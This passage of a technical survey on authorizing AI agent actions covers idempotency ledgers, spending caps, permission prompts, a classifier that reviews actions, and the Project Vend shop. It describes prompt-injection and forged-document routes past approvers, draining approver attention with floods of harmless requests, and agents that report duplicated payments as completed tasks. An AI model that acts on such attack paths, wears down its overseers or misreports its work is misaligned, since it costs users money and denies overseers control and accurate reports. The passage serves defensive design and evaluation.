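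The cap thus limits how much a successful attack can make one session cost. The ordinary sessions in the team's price comparison cost 1.4 cents on average, so a 10-cent cap lets an attacker make a session about seven times as expensive. If attacks pushed 100,000 such sessions to the cap, the bill would rise from 1,400 dollars to 10,000. A 3-cent cap would have let all of those ordinary sessions finish, but it would have stopped the 24 longer tasks, which cost about 10 cents each without an attack. The cost counter can't be used to tell one of those tasks from an attack that spends 9.9 cents.

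Operators can narrow the gap by setting a separate cap for each kind of task. They can also compare costs across sessions, since a rise from 1.4 to 10 cents would be obvious on the monthly bill. Jyotika Singh, who ran Forcepoint's simulation, doubts that the right people would see it. She told SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance departments rarely review how agents work.

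## One approval, several executions

A user who approves a $500 transfer expects the agent to make it once. But agents often request the same action twice because a call timed out, a program crashed or another agent took over the job. If the system grants a new permission for each request, one approval can lead to several transfers. An attacker may be able to cause this with a web page that contains an error message and an instruction to try again.

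Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. A user confirms one transfer of 500 dollars. The program that issues permissions gives the agent a single-use token, a code that allows one call. The agent makes the call and the bank sends the money, but the bank's reply never arrives. The agent can't tell whether the transfer went through, so it asks for permission again. The program still has the user's confirmation on file, so it issues a second token, and the agent sends another 500 dollars.

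Each token allowed only one call, as intended. The single-use rule would have stopped the agent from using the first token twice, but nothing connected the second token to the first. An issuer that checks only for the user's confirmation, and keeps no record of the tokens it has already issued, does not limit the total number of calls.

A single-use token that names the exact action can still allow repeated execution if the issuer will replace it under the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* compares several defences on 282 test workflows. One of them, *SUDP* (2026), ties each single-use grant to one exact operation. SUDP blocked every attempt to reuse a grant but allowed a new grant for the same confirmation in all 282 workflows. This may be unfair to SUDP, whose protocol requires the user's signature on each grant. The result applies to systems that can issue a second grant without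 asking the user again.

### How often agents repeat a call

Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, messages and deletions. They paired each action with each of four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran each pair three times per model family, for 10,152 runs.

| Outcome of the first call | Runs in which the agent requested it again |
|---|---|
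| Lost reply | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Handover to another agent, or restart | 24% |

Agents repeated the request in 4,036 runs (39.8%), with rates from 36% to 44% across the three families. An issuer that tracked only individual tokens created a new token for every repeated request.

These figures count requests, and a careful agent would first check whether the money had left the account. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) counted actual duplicates in 25,930 runs with simulated billing, email and other services. When the action had gone through but the reply was missing, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. Every task included an instruction to act exactly once, and duplicates became more common when Li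 removed it.

Checking doesn't help if the first request is still on its way. In that case the six leading models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 25%. When the network delivered a single request twice, the rate was 74%, and the agent saw no error. Agents that had caused a duplicate still reported the task as completed 90% of the time, so the user would have had little reason to check for duplicates.

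Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose an agent always completes the transfer within *T* seconds if the first request never reached the bank. In that case, it must send a second request within *T* seconds. Suppose instead that the first request reached the bank but takes longer than *T* to show up on the account. Until the agent sends the second request, it sees the same things in both cases. It therefore sends the second request in both, and the bank makes two transfers if the first request was only late.

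An agent can avoid duplicate executions by waiting, if it knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking cut duplicates to 1% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

### One record for each confirmation

Xu and colleagues built CapLease, which ties permission to the user's decision instead of to a token. It stores an authorization record with three parts, (*σ*, *e*, *b*), in a ledger, a database outside the agent:

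- *σ* is the action: the user, the operation, all its arguments and the account or other resource it affects.
- *e* is the confirmation, with an identifier for the occasion on which the user approved this action.
- *b* is the budget, the number of times the action may happen. For the 500 dollar transfer, *b* is 1.

The ledger allows only one record for each pair of *σ* and *e*. If the agent repeats a request, it gets the existing record with whatever budget remains. The agent's name and session are not part of *σ* or *e*, so a restart or a handover to another agent doesn't create a new budget.

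This also solves a problem with spending caps, which treat one debt paid twice the same as two debts of the same size. If the user has two debts of 500 dollars and confirms both payments, there are two confirmations and two records. The confirmation screen has to keep the same identifier when the page reloads, because otherwise one decision could create two records.

CapLease aims to keep three counts within the budget of each record:

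*N*(issued) ≤ *b*, *N*(admitted) ≤ *b* and *N*(effects) ≤ *b*.

The first counts the permissions that the ledger makes available, and limiting it prevents the second token in the example. The second counts the permissions that the ledger lets through for execution, and limiting it matters when two workers hold copies of the same permission and try to use it simultaneously. The third counts what happens in the outside world, such as transfers the bank makes.

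### Issue, prepare and commit

For a budget of 1, CapLease works as follows:

1. Issue: the ledger checks that the confirmation matches the action and creates the record, or finds the existing one.
2. Prepare: just before the call, the ledger changes the record's state from "issued" to "prepared" in one indivisible step. If eight workers try this together, only one succeeds.
3. The worker sends the call to the bank with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat.
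4. Commit: the bank returns a receipt with the same key, and the ledger marks the record as "committed".

A bank that supports idempotency keys records the keys it has received. When a key arrives a second time, the bank returns the result of the first request and moves no more money. The technique is not specific to agents. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard way to include such a key in ordinary web requests.

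The table follows the transfer from the example through CapLease:

| Event | State of the record | Transfers made |
|---|---|---|
| User confirms the transfer | Issued | 0 |
| Worker prepares the call | Prepared | 0 |
| Bank sends the money, but its reply never arrives | Prepared | 1 |
| Agent asks for permission again and gets the same record | Prepared | 1 |
| Worker resends the call with the same key, and the bank returns the first result | Committed | 1 |
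| Agent asks a third time, and the ledger refuses | Committed | 1 |

The user can cancel while the record is in the "issued" state. After that, the money may already have moved, so CapLease finishes the call instead.

The key has to stay the same for every retry of one payment and differ between payments. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. A retry in the next period or by another agent therefore gets a new key, and the bank would treat it as a new payment. Two genuine payments with the same contents in one period would share a key, and the bank would make only one. CapLease avoids these problems by computing the key from the record's identifier, the number of the use within the budget and the tool's name.

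### Services that ignore the key

If the receiving service ignores the key, the bounds on permissions issued and admitted still hold, but the bound on effects fails, because the ledger controls what the agent may send but not what the bank does with it. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated service that ignored keys. When a crash came after the action but before the receipt, the retry repeated the action.

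After an uncertain result, CapLease resends the same prepared call, and the paper gives no limit on the number of attempts. A service that ignored keys and never returned a receipt could therefore charge 500 dollars each time. The operator should cap these retries, or have the agent stop and ask a person when a service doesn't support keys. In Li's experiment, leading models duplicated actions less often when they couldn't check the result (13%) than when they could (about 30%), because they usually asked the human operator when they couldn't check.

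In Li's simulation, 11 operations were unsafe to repeat, and only 2 of them accepted an idempotency key. Li thinks many real services are no better. When Li added keys to all 11, agents used them in 98% of runs without a reminder, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried late requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates arose when the agent had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

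Text in an agent's input can also lead the model to choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) asked models what to do after a timeout, when retrying with the original key was safe. GPT-5.6 Luna chose to retry with that key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna chose the original key in only 10 trials, and it retried with the invalid key in 11 and left the task unresolved in 19. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra always chose correctly. The experiment didn't involve an attacker, but one could easily put such a label on a web page. Trusted code should therefore attach the key, as it does in CapLease, and replace any key that the model supplies.

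### Tests with simultaneous requests and crashes

Xu and colleagues tested each of the 282 actions with eight workers competing for one permission, and never saw more than one succeed. They also ran 12,000 tests, killing and restarting the program at one of twelve points. As long as the service honoured the key, no action happened twice and no used permission became usable again. A further 7,896 tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 found no violation of any of the three bounds. Legitimate requests could use their whole budget, so CapLease did not get these results by refusing everything. The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

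An ordinary server ledger with the same records and steps prevented repeated executions as well as CapLease did. CapLease gives the worker a signed document describing the permission, while the server ledger gives it only a reference to a record on the server. The signed document lets separate programs inspect the permission but adds no protection against repeats. A company that already has a reliable database can get the same protection from a table of confirmations and a rule against duplicate entries.

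The tests found no failures, which is unsurprising because the database rules forbid exactly what the tests count. Mistakes are more likely in the information the ledger receives. The ledger has to treat "500" and "500.00" as the same payment, or the agent could get a second budget by changing the format. In a test of 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share of pairs that were not matched from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules did not wrongly merge any of another 324 pairs whose calls had different effects.

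A mistake in a tool's description can do more damage. When Xu and colleagues marked tools that change data as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security tests ended in an unsafe action. The ledger counts how often an agent uses a permission but can't detect whether the system should have granted it.

### One budget shared between agents

If a user approves one payment and two agents are working on the task, the agents need a shared counter, because they can't split a budget of 1 between them. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system with such a counter. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, the allowed values or sources for its sensitive arguments, and a number of uses. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill of $100, the permission might allow one payment of $100 to a company called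 BillPay.

ToolFence keeps two counters for each permission, one for free uses and one for held uses. Before a call, ordinary code moves one use from free to held. If the call succeeds, the use is spent. If there is proof that the call never ran, the use becomes free again. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays held until the system establishes what happened. Two agents that try to make the same payment therefore can't both reserve its only use. The paper gives this as a worked example and doesn't measure it separately.

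ToolFence is more cautious than CapLease after a lost reply. It holds the use instead of resending the call, so it doesn't need the bank to recognise a key. But a payment that never went through may stay unpaid until someone sorts it out.

Li and colleagues did measure the effect of budgets in general. They built a set of 551 proposed actions. Some came from tests with an older model, Qwen3-8B, and the team added others, including attempts to reuse spent permissions. Without a budget, ToolFence accepted 45% of unauthorized actions in a set of banking tasks and 40% in a second benchmark. Budgets lowered these rates to 6% and 0%, and ToolFence still accepted every legitimate action. The size of the drop depends on how many reuse attempts the team added, so it doesn't show how common such attempts are in practice. In the five unauthorized actions that ToolFence still accepted, the attacker's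 account number appeared in the user's own request.

ToolFence also has a model that can add a permission missing from the original list. A call that fails because its budget is used up doesn't go to this model. If it did, an attacker who manipulated the model could get a new budget for an old approval.

### A policy that changed after a summary

Some systems derive permissions from the conversation. When a conversation nears the maximum length a model can read, the program running the agent has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) showed that this process, called context compaction, can attribute an attacker's words to the user.

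Progent reads the user's request and writes a policy that lists the permitted actions. In one example from a study of Progent, a user asks how much they spent in March. A transaction in the bank records contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. A summary later describes the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's latest message and writes a new policy that permits one transfer to the attacker's account.

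Progent normally writes one policy per session, which would have prevented this. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request because agents completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 with new policies. Their test inserted the summary as a user message, as Claude Code and Codex did in all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded.

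Their remedy is to show the agent the summary but write the policy from the user's own messages. They tested it on 40 attacked episodes, with the old model GPT-4o mini as the agent:

| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Policies that name the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| User's messages | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
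| User's messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |

The single attack in the last row also succeeded without compaction. Even with the remedy, two to six policies in each condition would have allowed the attacker's transfer, because the user's request had not specified the recipient.

Newer models write safer summaries, but only against some attacks. When a summary retained the attacker's account from an injected instruction, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged it in 219 of 220 cases, but they rarely flagged false information. In another test, the user gave their landlord's account number, and a forged notice later gave a different number but contained no instruction. When the user then asked the agent to pay the rent, the policy based on the summary allowed payment to the forged account in 290 of 320 cases. Policies written by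 GPT-5.5 still allowed it in 59% of cases. Policies based on the user's own messages never allowed it.

A better summary can't fully solve this. Let *p* be the chance that a policy accepts an account number from a genuine notice, and *q* the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Fei and colleagues prove that if the policy judges by the text alone, *p* − *q* can't exceed the statistical distance between genuine and forged notices. For a perfect forgery that distance is zero, so the policy accepts both equally often and needs separate evidence of who wrote the text to tell them apart.

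### Where to keep the record

The conversation is therefore a poor place to record that a permission was granted or used. A summary that omits a completed payment could make the payment look still due.

A file that the agent can edit is not a reliable record of what the user requested. In October 2026, OpenAI changed Codex so that its reviewing model attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. When Fei and colleagues rewrote saved summaries to request a payment to an attacker, the earlier version approved 5 of 33 payment calls and the new version approved none. But their own filter, which used a similar rule, accepted old user messages that an attacker had copied into a file the agent could edit.

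Their remedy is to add a code that only a program with a secret key can produce to each user message when it arrives. Before writing a policy, the system checks that every message is genuine and in order, and that none are missing. If any check fails, the policy permits nothing. Without the check for missing messages, an attacker could remove "cancel that payment" and restore a permission the user had withdrawn. The codes are unnecessary if the messages stay in storage that the agent can't change.

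The count of uses also has to survive a crash, so the ledger must save it to disk before the call goes out. As with a daily budget, all the agents and servers that can act on a confirmation must share one ledger. Restoring an old backup is dangerous, because the confirmation for a payment made since the backup would appear unused. CapLease's guarantees assume that no such restore happens.

The receiving service needs its own record of the keys it has received, but it may not keep that record forever. The simulated service in *RetryBench* guarantees to store keys for only 24 hours. If an agent crashes on Friday and restarts on Monday, such a service could treat a retry as a new payment even though the key is the same. After a gap that long, the agent should check the account or ask the user before it sends the money again.

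## Approving each action: permission prompts and an AI manager

A ledger can ensure that an agent uses an approval only once, but the quality of the decision depends on the approver. The approver may be a person or a second model, and may face hundreds of requests. Anthropic has published figures on both kinds of approver. Its coding agent, Claude Code, for a long time asked the user before most actions. In Project Vend, a small shop run by Claude, one model approved another's financial decisions.

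### How people answer permission prompts

In its manual mode, Claude Code waits for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

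Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task, but they can reject a plan because it is clumsy, so that figure doesn't measure how carefully they check for danger either.

Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than auto mode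 alone.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue lowered the refusal rate, but even fresh reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands. The testers' own files were not at risk, and people protecting their own work may check more carefully.

Some prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine even if the script contains harmful commands.

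Suppose the email assistant from the invoice example asks before each of its forty payments of 50 dollars. If the user has a 17% chance of catching each one and stops the agent at the first catch, the attacker gets about five payments on average, or 244 dollars. If the chance is 5%, the average is nearly 17 payments, or 828 dollars. A user might notice payments more readily than shell commands, but a budget of 200 dollars limits the loss even if the user approves every payment.

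Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### What auto mode checks

Auto mode is now the starting mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. It treats actions in three ways:

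1. Tools that only read run at once, as do actions that the user has approved through a narrow rule.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later.
3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the tool results, where an injected instruction would appear. The classifier first gives a quick verdict that leans towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, it checks the action again, this time with reasoning. The probes that check incoming text warn the agent but don't block anything.

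Unlike a per-action control, this classifier can detect that the agent has already requested thirty payments, but not whether they went through, because it doesn't receive the results. Its default rules cover dangers such as destroying data, leaking it or disabling security measures, but Anthropic doesn't describe a running total of any kind.

Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced auto mode:

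| Test | Number of actions | Quick verdict alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something as consent, sometimes the user's earlier approval of a similar action. An approver that remembers past requests can therefore approve later ones too easily if it treats the first approval as permission for the rest.

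*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was vague. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorized actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the others. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety. In Apollo's tests, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. Both teams chose hard cases, so neither result predicts the error rate in ordinary work.

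Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

Auto mode also did well against injected instructions in a test by the company Trajectory Labs, where none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models that used it. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards, so the test reveals little about how much protection auto mode adds. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Rehberger later got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

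The main benefit for users is fewer interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Willison noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers.

### What happens after a refusal

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

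This is a limit on refused requests. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in twenty. The real figures are probably lower, because repeated attempts are rarely independent. Still, twenty is a generous limit for a classifier that misses this many dangerous actions.

The limit also doesn't stop a harmful action that the classifier allows every time, since only blocks count towards it. When the limit is reached, the decision goes to a person, who may be a worse judge than the classifier. But the person has the advantage of seeing few prompts in auto mode and knowing that something has gone wrong.

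### A shop that couldn't stop giving discounts

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Customers persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and others then cited those discounts to get their own prices lowered. It also gave away goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

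One employee asked why Claudius offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Customers persuaded Claudius openly, without the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. Claudius was supposed to read their messages and could have refused any request, so the shop isn't evidence of how often injections succeed. It does show how a model handles the same kind of request from many people over weeks.

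For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius got newer models, better tools and a manager. The manager was another agent, Seymour Cash, which told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. The number of concessions to customers changed as follows:

| Concession | Change after the manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
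| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It granted about eight times as many, or over 800, for an approval rate of about 89%. People using Claude Code approve a similar share, 93%, but many more of the shop's requests deserved a refusal.

A refund or a store credit costs the shop the whole price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic doesn't give the sums, but an invented example shows how extra refunds could cancel the savings from fewer discounts. Suppose a shop grants 100 discounts of 1 dollar and 10 refunds of 4 dollars each month, at a cost of 140 dollars. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, it grants 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which also cost 140 dollars. The shop needed a single budget covering all concessions, because a budget for discounts alone would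 not have limited the refunds.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in discounts the manager caused. Claudius also had better instructions and could now see what each item had cost, and customers were getting tired of haggling. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager.

Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and tended to miss the same problems. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, both agents supported it. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. If two approvers each miss 10% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad requests get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% get past both, and the second approver only adds delay.

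A simple procedure helped more than the manager did. Claudius had to look up the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were more realistic.

### A forged board meeting

In November 2025 Anthropic let the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop. The first, without a manager, followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

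The second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, refused price cuts for a while. The journalist who had invented the Soviet machine then produced a forged company document and board minutes saying that the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve anything and had halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

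Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals and rules because the conversation had grown so long. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use. Both models are now old, and a current one might well check who was on the board. But the manager's authority depended on its own judgment of what was true, so a convincing enough document could take that authority away. Ordinary code that rejected any price below cost would have kept doing so regardless of the minutes.

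### What the approver needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies how much it helps an approver to see more than the latest request. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

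Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
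| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The final improvement, between the log and the statement of the combined effect, may be due to chance, because only 20 people used each screen. The volunteers were far more alert than most users would be, because half the requests were unsafe. Even with the best screen, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

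An automated check needs the history even more. Hossain and colleagues' monitor found 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when it had no record of those steps.

A shop manager reviewing a discount request would mostly need totals from the history of earlier requests. The request might read, "This is the customer's tenth request this month. The previous nine were granted and were worth 38 dollars in total. The shop has used 460 dollars of its 500 dollar discount allowance." The manager could then refuse a discount that would have looked reasonable by itself.

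These numbers would have to come from the till, because if Claudius wrote the summary, a customer who had persuaded Claudius could influence what the manager read. Code could also refuse anything above the 500 dollars without asking the manager, so that forged minutes could not raise the total.

### Limiting the number of requests

More approval requests can make an agent less safe if they wear out the approver. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with an invented reviewer who judges the first *C* requests perfectly and then tires. The chance of a correct decision after *n* requests is

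*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, the reviewer is right half the time by the 50th request and only 20% of the time from the 65th. A guard chose which actions to send to this reviewer from a set of 125, many of which were deliberately hard to judge. When the guard sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions, even though it sometimes let a dangerous action run without review.

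This result depends on the assumed curve, in which people start out perfect. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 17% at the start, so the 64% figure can't be used to decide how many actions a real system should send for approval. But their later drop to 5% supports the general idea that each unnecessary prompt makes the next one less useful.

An attacker who controls an agent could exploit this by having it send many harmless requests before the harmful one. In Turan's simulation, when the guard sent most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent only about a quarter of them, the attack failed until the number of harmless actions reached about 100.

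A cap on approval requests would help here, but few agents seem to have one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured seven systems and found that none limited how many approval requests an agent could send in a run.

When an agent reaches such a cap, the system should refuse further actions that need approval. Otherwise, an attacker could use up the cap first and then act without approval. An attacker could still use up the requests to block the user's genuine work. The user would lose time but no money, and the sudden stop would be a reason to check what the agent had been doing.

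Refused requests should count for more than approved ones. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) use agents that try another way after a refusal, much as the shop's customers did. If Seymour Cash had judged every request independently and approved eight out of nine, a customer who asked twice would have succeeded 99% of the time. Making customers wait a week after a refusal before asking again would have made its refusals more effective.

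A cap on questions can also make the agent choose them better. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget of interruptions for a whole task, so a trivial question leaves less room for an important one. An operator can occasionally plant a request containing a known error to check whether the approver is still paying attention, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The planted request must have no effect if the person approves it.

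### Approving a plan or an allowance once

A user could approve one plan or one allowance instead of judging forty payments. The user can then spend several minutes on a single decision and see the total. Claude Code's plan mode works partly this way, blocking changes to files until the user has approved a plan.

Setting rules in advance helps only if the rules settle whether the agent may act. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group had a model that handled clear cases and asked about the rest. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for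 each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things.

| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model handles clear cases | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people with standing rules were the least protected. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. The study does not establish why. Perhaps people who had set a rule felt that the system was already protecting them.

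The categories were also very broad. A person who chose "never" for spending would have blocked both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport. An allowance can be more precise, for example by letting the agent spend up to 200 dollars with three named suppliers by Friday. Code can enforce these limits without another prompt, and can also cap the number of payments, as CapLease does for each confirmation.

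People may grant too much. If a task usually costs 60 dollars and the user allows 200 to avoid being asked again, an attacker can take the other 140. An allowance of 80 dollars would leave an attacker only 20, but the user would have to approve more spending whenever a task cost more than that. The Claude Code users who allowed every Python program similarly accepted more risk in exchange for fewer prompts. Auto mode now ignores such rules, because they would let almost anything bypass the classifier.

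If the agent writes its plan after reading a hostile email, the plan may include the attacker's payment, and a user who likes the other steps may not notice it. If the agent writes the plan first, "pay the invoices in my inbox" will cover the forged invoice too. The user can approve the allowance before the agent reads anything and require a separate approval for any payee they have never paid. That should produce few enough prompts for the user to read each one. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on, even with auto mode as the default.

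## Rules that look at the sequence and speed of calls

Many useful rules depend on what happened earlier in a run, or on how recently it happened. For example, a monitor can require approval for every payee the user has never paid only if it has a record of whom the user has paid. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much such rules add to checks on single calls. They replayed tool calls from runs that other researchers had recorded, rather than running agents themselves, and checked them with MonPoly, a program that compares a log of events against rules written in formal logic.

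### Four classes of rule

The study sorts rules by what a monitor has to look at. Here is one example each of a rule about the current call, a rule about earlier events and a rule about timing, where *p* is a payee, *a* an amount and *d* a device:

| What the rule looks at | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Current call | No transfer may exceed 500 dollars | transfer(*p*, *a*) requires *a* ≤ 500 |
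| Earlier events | Money may go only to a payee already in the user's account records | transfer(*p*) requires EARLIER known(*p*) |
| Timing | The agent may operate a device at most twice in six hours | operate(*d*) requires COUNT(operate(*d*), last 6 hours) ≤ 2 |

EARLIER means that the log already contains the event, however long ago it happened. COUNT includes the call that is waiting for a decision.

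The fourth class is rules about the meaning of text, which this kind of monitor cannot check. It can detect that the agent is sending an email, but not that the email contains dangerous medical advice. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records where most of the harm lies in the text, the study's rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones.

### What the rules caught and missed

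The main tests used two collections of attacks. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, and hides injected instructions in what the agent reads. Kekatos and colleagues used its recordings of GPT-4o, now an old model. *STAC* (2025) contains 483 attacks that chain together tool calls which look harmless individually. Agents carried out 91.2% of these attacks on average, and defences written into the prompt gave only limited protection. The STAC attacks span up to five user messages, so they resemble attacks by a malicious user more than instructions hidden in an email.

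The study applied five general rules to both collections. Each requires approval before the agent destroys data, switches off a protection, makes a payment, sends data out, or changes a setting or device. The monitor recognised these actions and approvals by words in the tool's name, such as "delete" or "confirm".

| | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks flagged | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
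| Successful attacks missed | 577 | 136 |
| Ordinary runs flagged | 36 of 123 (29.3%) | No ordinary runs in the set |

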